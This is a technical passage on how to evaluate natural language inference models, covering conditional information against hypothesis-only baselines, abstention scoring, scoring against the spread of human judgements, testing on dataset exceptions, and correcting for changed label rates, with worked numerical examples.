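For NLI, the useful quantity is the information that the premise adds once the model has the hypothesis:

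$$I_{\mathcal V}(\text{premise} \to \text{label} \mid \text{hypothesis}) = H_{\mathcal V}(\text{label} \mid \text{hypothesis}) - H_{\mathcal V}(\text{label} \mid \text{hypothesis, premise}).$$

This conditional version comes from *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), a study of what the internal representations of language models encode. To avoid penalising a representation for lacking information that a baseline already supplies, they compare two models that both receive the baseline, and add the representation to only one.

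The SNLI figures for BERT show why this matters. They are measured in bits. With three equally common labels, an input can supply at most log<sub>2</sub> 3, or 1.585, bits of information about the label.

| Input | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 | 1.187 |
| Both sentences, words shuffled | 1.130 | 0.984 | 1.224 | 1.113 |
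| Hypothesis only | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.585 | 0.570 |
| Premise only | 0.032 | −0.016 | −0.016 | 0.000 |
| Words that both sentences share | 0.415 | 0.177 | 0.298 | 0.297 |

Adding the premise to the hypothesis raises the information about the label from 0.570 to 1.187 bits, so the premise contributes about 0.62 bits, slightly more than half of the total. The premise provides no useful information by itself, so subtracting the hypothesis's 0.570 bits from its score would misleadingly give it a negative value. The typical (geometric mean) probability that BERT gives to the correct label is 33% with no input, about 49% with the hypothesis and about 76% with both sentences.

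The same calculation works for a single example, by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give the correct label. Suppose a hypothesis-only model gives "Nobody is singing" a 90% chance of being a contradiction. If the premise describes a choir and the full-input model raises this to 95%, the premise has added log<sub>2</sub>(0.95/0.90), or 0.08 bits. If the premise describes an empty hall, the correct label is entailment, which the hypothesis-only model gave a 5% chance. If the full-input model raises this to 80%, the premise has added log<sub>2</sub>(0.80/0.05), or 4 bits. A model therefore isn't penalised for starting from a sensible default, and it scores highest when the premise overturns that default.

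Conditional information measures how much the second sentence helps, whether by inference or by a shortcut that involves both sentences, so a high figure does not prove that the model reasons well about the premise. Shuffling the words leaves 94% of the information intact, so BERT gets nearly all of it without using word order. Word overlap also counts as information from the premise, although HANS shows that a model relying on it can go badly wrong.

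The figure also depends on the hypothesis-only model. If one architecture is poor at predicting labels from hypotheses alone, the premise will appear to add more for it than for a better architecture. An evaluator comparing two systems should therefore use the same strong hypothesis-only baseline for both.

### Declining to answer

Most tests require a model to choose a label for every example. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that this encourages models to guess from weak correlations, because guessing carries no penalty. They gave a sentiment model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could express delight or disappointment. The model labeled it positive with 99.99% confidence, and three methods for tracing its decision each ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. They offer this as an illustration and do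 not claim that it shows how common the problem is.

They suggest including unanswerable questions in datasets and letting models abstain, or ask the user for more information, whenever their confidence is low. They do not give a scoring rule, but a simple one would award one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and −*c* for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points from answering, so it should answer only if

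$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a penalty of three points, the threshold is 75%. The evaluator has to choose the penalty based on how harmful a mistake would be where the model will be used, and should publish both the share of items the model answered and its accuracy on them.

In NLI, abstaining is different from answering "neutral". A neutral label means the premise, once understood, leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. A model should abstain when the label depends on a reading the text does not settle. For the boats that sank in the Pacific and the Atlantic, it could ask whether the sentences describe the same sinking.

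This part of the protocol conflicts with the defence of fallback meanings, since a model that always asked which year the user meant would be useless. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe knowing when a guess is reasonable as an open research question. The test therefore needs some items where ordinary readers agree on the default meaning and some where they don't.

### Few training examples, large test sets

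A model that never trains on hundreds of thousands of elicited pairs has less chance to learn the habits of the people who wrote them. Schwartz and Stanovsky therefore favour testing models with only instructions or a few solved examples, and moving annotation effort from training sets to large test sets. As a rule of thumb, they would switch once the best models come close to human scores on a task.

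They acknowledge that a model might still pick up correlations from the few examples or from its pretraining text. GPT-3's behaviour changed considerably when Elazar and colleagues added nine MultiNLI examples to its prompt, so evaluators should report results with and without examples.

Their proposal for richer contexts mainly concerns training. They suggest adding documents with negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor to the training data. Evaluators could also use this list to choose test items, but a natural sample may contain few sarcastic sentences, so they would have to collect extra ones and report the results on them separately.

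### Scoring against the spread of human answers

If the correct answer is what ordinary readers conclude, a test has to account for readers who disagree. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and showed each pair to 50 people, who used a slider to rate how likely the hypothesis was, given the premise. Removing unreliable workers and answers left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

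They then asked whether the disagreement was noise around one true answer. For each pair, they fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture that could have several peaks to some of the ratings, then tested both on ten ratings they had set aside. Most pairs had a single peak, but in 20% of pairs a second peak accounted for more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra peaks generally helped predict those ten ratings. In one such pair, raters disagreed over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

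In a further experiment, people disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for pairs of single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 when the premise was a full paragraph. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people who see less context fall back on the same conventional readings, which supports the idea of shared fallback meanings. The result also makes richer contexts less likely to always settle the label. However, longer texts are more tiring to judge, which could explain some of the added variance.

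Pavlick and Kwiatkowski propose comparing a model's probabilities with the human distribution by cross-entropy:

$$-\sum_{y} q(y)\,\log_2 p(y),$$

where *q*(*y*) is the share of people who chose label *y* and *p*(*y*) is the model's probability for it. Suppose 60% of people choose entailment and 40% choose neutral. A model that gives entailment 98% and each other label 1% scores 2.67 bits. One that gives 60% to entailment, 35% to neutral and 5% to contradiction scores 1.05, close to the minimum of 0.97. Ordinary accuracy would treat the two models as equally good, since both pick the majority label.

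Models do not automatically learn this spread of human answers. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fine-tuned BERT on each dataset and examined only the pairs where it agreed with the majority. The cross-entropy between its probabilities and the human answers was still 0.37, compared with 0.03 for answers sampled from the model's own probabilities. BERT's confidence depended mostly on the dataset. It was nearly always high on SNLI and nearly always low on RTE2, an older entailment dataset, regardless of how people judged the individual pair.

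*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) treats disagreement as a property of the population rather than a failure of individual annotators. It scores six models by two measures of the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the annotators'. One measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the cross-entropy minus its minimum, so a perfect match scores zero. According to *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), researchers have found that training on the spread of answers brings models closer to human judgements and improves their accuracy on the single majority label.

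The spread of labels alone does not show why people disagree. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) distinguishes cases where people share one reading but find the inference only probable from cases where they read the sentences differently and are each certain. The difference matters when a model can abstain and ask the user a question, because the answer can settle which reading is meant but cannot make a probable inference certain. To tell these cases apart, evaluators would need annotators' explanations or several labels from each person.

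This kind of scoring also conflicts with the demand for large test sets. A set of 10,000 pairs with 50 ratings each needs half a million judgements. At the rate Pavlick and Kwiatkowski paid, 30 cents for 20 pairs, these would cost $7,500 before fees. A cheaper plan would collect a few labels for every pair and 50 for a random subset.

### Training on the pattern, testing on the exceptions

A natural sample contains few exceptions to its own regularities, so a high score on it is little evidence that a model handles exceptions well. Nobody can remove every bias from a dataset, according to the paper on the limits of balancing, which Roy Schwartz co-wrote. Partly balancing a training set also makes the remaining biases, and their effect on a model, harder to see. In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) therefore propose removing the exceptions from the training set and the typical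 examples from the test set, so that models are tested only on exceptions.

They identify exceptions in three ways. The first picks examples for which a full-input model assigns low confidence to the correct label during training. The second does the same with a hypothesis-only model. The third sorts examples into ten clusters by a trained model's internal representations and picks those whose label is not the most common in their cluster. For MultiNLI, each method leaves 79% of the training data.

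The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa-large. The model in the HANS rows trained on the data left by the clustering method.

| Test items | Trained on all of MultiNLI | Trained without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MultiNLI | 90.4% | 88.4% |
| Exceptions, by full-input confidence | 59.9% | 51.7% |
| Exceptions, by hypothesis-only confidence | 79.7% | 68.2% |
| Exceptions, by cluster | 71.9% | 50.5% |
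| HANS, entailed | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| HANS, not entailed | 56.5% | 2.9% |

A smaller training set does not explain these drops, because models trained on a random 79% of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it. Trained without the exceptions, RoBERTa learned defaults that it could not override. It lost only two points on the ordinary test but 21 on the exceptions found by clustering, and it almost always answered "entailment" on HANS. On QQP, its accuracy on exceptions fell from 73.5% to 31.3%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

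Putting 20% of the exceptions back into the training data recovered about half of the lost accuracy, but even with 70% back, the model did not match one trained on the full data. Of two existing remedies, giving biased examples less weight raised the MultiNLI score from 50.5% to only 50.7%, and training on ambiguous examples raised it to only 51.4%.

For the natural-property view, this split is a useful extra test but a poor main one, because readers meet exceptions as they learn a language. Reif and Schwartz also recommend using it alongside the ordinary test set. The first method, like adversarial filtering, may also favour mislabelled items, since a model tends to have low confidence in a wrong label. The exceptions are only 13% to 21% of each test set, which is too few when the original set is small. Reif and Schwartz did not test few-shot models, so their results do not show whether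 the prompted models that Schwartz and Stanovsky prefer would do better.

### Correcting for a changed label rate

A default, such as the link between pizza and praise in Eisenstein's toy language, can be right in one setting and wrong in another. If a model has learned how often each label goes with a hypothesis, an evaluator can replace those rates with the rates in the new setting.

*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) develops this correction for any feature whose link with the label varies. It compares the correction to medical diagnosis, where what a positive test means depends on how common the disease is among the patients, so a doctor who moves to another hospital should update their estimate of that rate rather than ignore it.

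For NLI, the correction follows from the formula that Asael and colleagues used to separate the two parts of a prediction. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model learns in training is

$$p_{\text{train}}(y \mid P,H) \propto p(P \mid y,H)\;p_{\text{train}}(y \mid H),$$

where *P* is the premise, *H* the hypothesis and *y* the label. Dividing by the training rate *p*<sub>train</sub>(*y* | *H*) leaves the evidence from the premise. Multiplying by the rate in the setting of use gives

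$$p_{\text{use}}(y \mid P,H) \propto p_{\text{train}}(y \mid P,H)\;\frac{p_{\text{use}}(y \mid H)}{p_{\text{train}}(y \mid H)}.$$

Suppose 80% of hypotheses of a certain kind were contradictions in training, but only 40% are in use, and the model gives one of them a 0.7 probability of being a contradiction. Treating the other two labels as one, the corrected weights are

$$0.7 \times \frac{0.4}{0.8} = 0.35 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.3 \times \frac{0.6}{0.2} = 0.90,$$

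and the corrected probability of contradiction is 0.35/(0.35 + 0.90), or 0.28. The answer changes because the premise was evidence against contradiction all along. It had lowered the probability from 80% to 70%, and from a starting point of 40% the same evidence lowers it to 28%.

The derivation assumes that *p*(*P* | *y*, *H*) is the same in both settings. The premises that contradict a given hypothesis, for example, must be of the same kind, and only their number may change. This is plausible when a newspaper's readers start to submit more false claims about the same topics, but doubtful when a model moves from photo captions to contracts, because the premises are different. The model's probabilities must also be well calibrated, so that events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.

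Evaluators can sometimes estimate the new rates without labelled data. Sun and colleagues start with the training rates, correct the model's predictions on unlabelled examples from the new setting, average the corrected predictions to get new rates, and repeat until the rates settle. The method raised average accuracy from 93.2% to 95.2% on a set of bird photographs where the link between species and background had changed, but lowered it from 88.0% to 85.0% on a set of online comments. On MultiNLI, with negation as the varying feature, it scored 82.6%, against 82.7% for ordinary training. The MultiNLI training and test data had much the same mix of labels and negation, so this result does not show how well the correction works for NLI when the rates change.

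The correction can also help diagnose errors. If a model's accuracy recovers once it has the right rates, the errors came from its defaults, not from how it processed the premise. But an evaluator should not apply the correction to every regularity. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that relying on some features may be problematic or even forbidden, even if they predict well.

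### Pairs that have no setting of use

All of this assumes that premise–hypothesis pairs occur outside datasets, but SNLI's pairs do not. Nobody comes across a photo caption paired with a sentence written to contradict it, so there is no natural rate at which "Nobody is singing" is a contradiction, only the rate that the annotation task produced. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* also identifies the somewhat artificial task as a possible source of disagreement between annotators.

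A defender can reply by using different data. Most pairs in RTE2 came from the output of search systems run on news text, and experts labelled them. *Distributed NLI* (2021) points out that other language systems use NLI models for intermediate steps or as a source of training rewards, and the pairs the model receives in those systems are natural in the sense the defender needs. Such pairs also have artifacts, such as a link between word overlap and entailment, but that link will still hold in use if the same search engine supplies the pairs.

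Another reply is that NLI was always a stand-in for applications, so the pairs need not be natural as long as the scores predict which models will be useful. An evaluator would have to support this claim by comparing NLI scores with performance in real applications. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski prefer tasks that are as natural as possible, but concede that truly natural annotation is difficult.

Changing the data is the stronger reply, but it means no longer using SNLI and MultiNLI as the main tests. Elicited data has no setting from which to take the right label rates, so a defender of natural regularities has no good argument against the modest defect view's requirement that the hypothesis alone should not reveal the label.

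### Two models under both protocols

Which model wins can depend on the evaluation protocol. Suppose we compare two models on a test set where a hypothesis-only classifier gets two-thirds of the items right. Those items are Easy, and the remaining third are Hard.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 94% | 88% |
| Hard items | 64% | 72% |
| All items, two-thirds Easy | 84.0% | 82.7% |
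| Reweighted to one-third Easy | 74.0% | 77.3% |

Under the natural-property protocol, A wins by 1.3 points if the test set fairly represents the setting where the model will be used. Under the defect protocol, B wins by eight points on the Hard items, and by 3.3 after reweighting so that the hypothesis-only classifier does no better than chance. Asael and colleagues found this kind of reversal in practice when they compared their model with and without the learned default.

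If *e* is the share of Easy items, the two models tie when

$$94e + 64(1-e) = 88e + 72(1-e), \qquad e = \frac{8}{14} \approx 0.57.$$

A is the better choice wherever the hypothesis-only classifier would be right on more than 57% of items, and B is better elsewhere. This assumes that each model's accuracy stays the same on the items the classifier gets right and on those it gets wrong. An evaluator can estimate the classifier's accuracy by running it on a labelled sample from the setting of use. If it is right on only 40% of that sample, B scores 78.4% and A scores 76.0%, so someone who regards the regularities as natural should choose B too.
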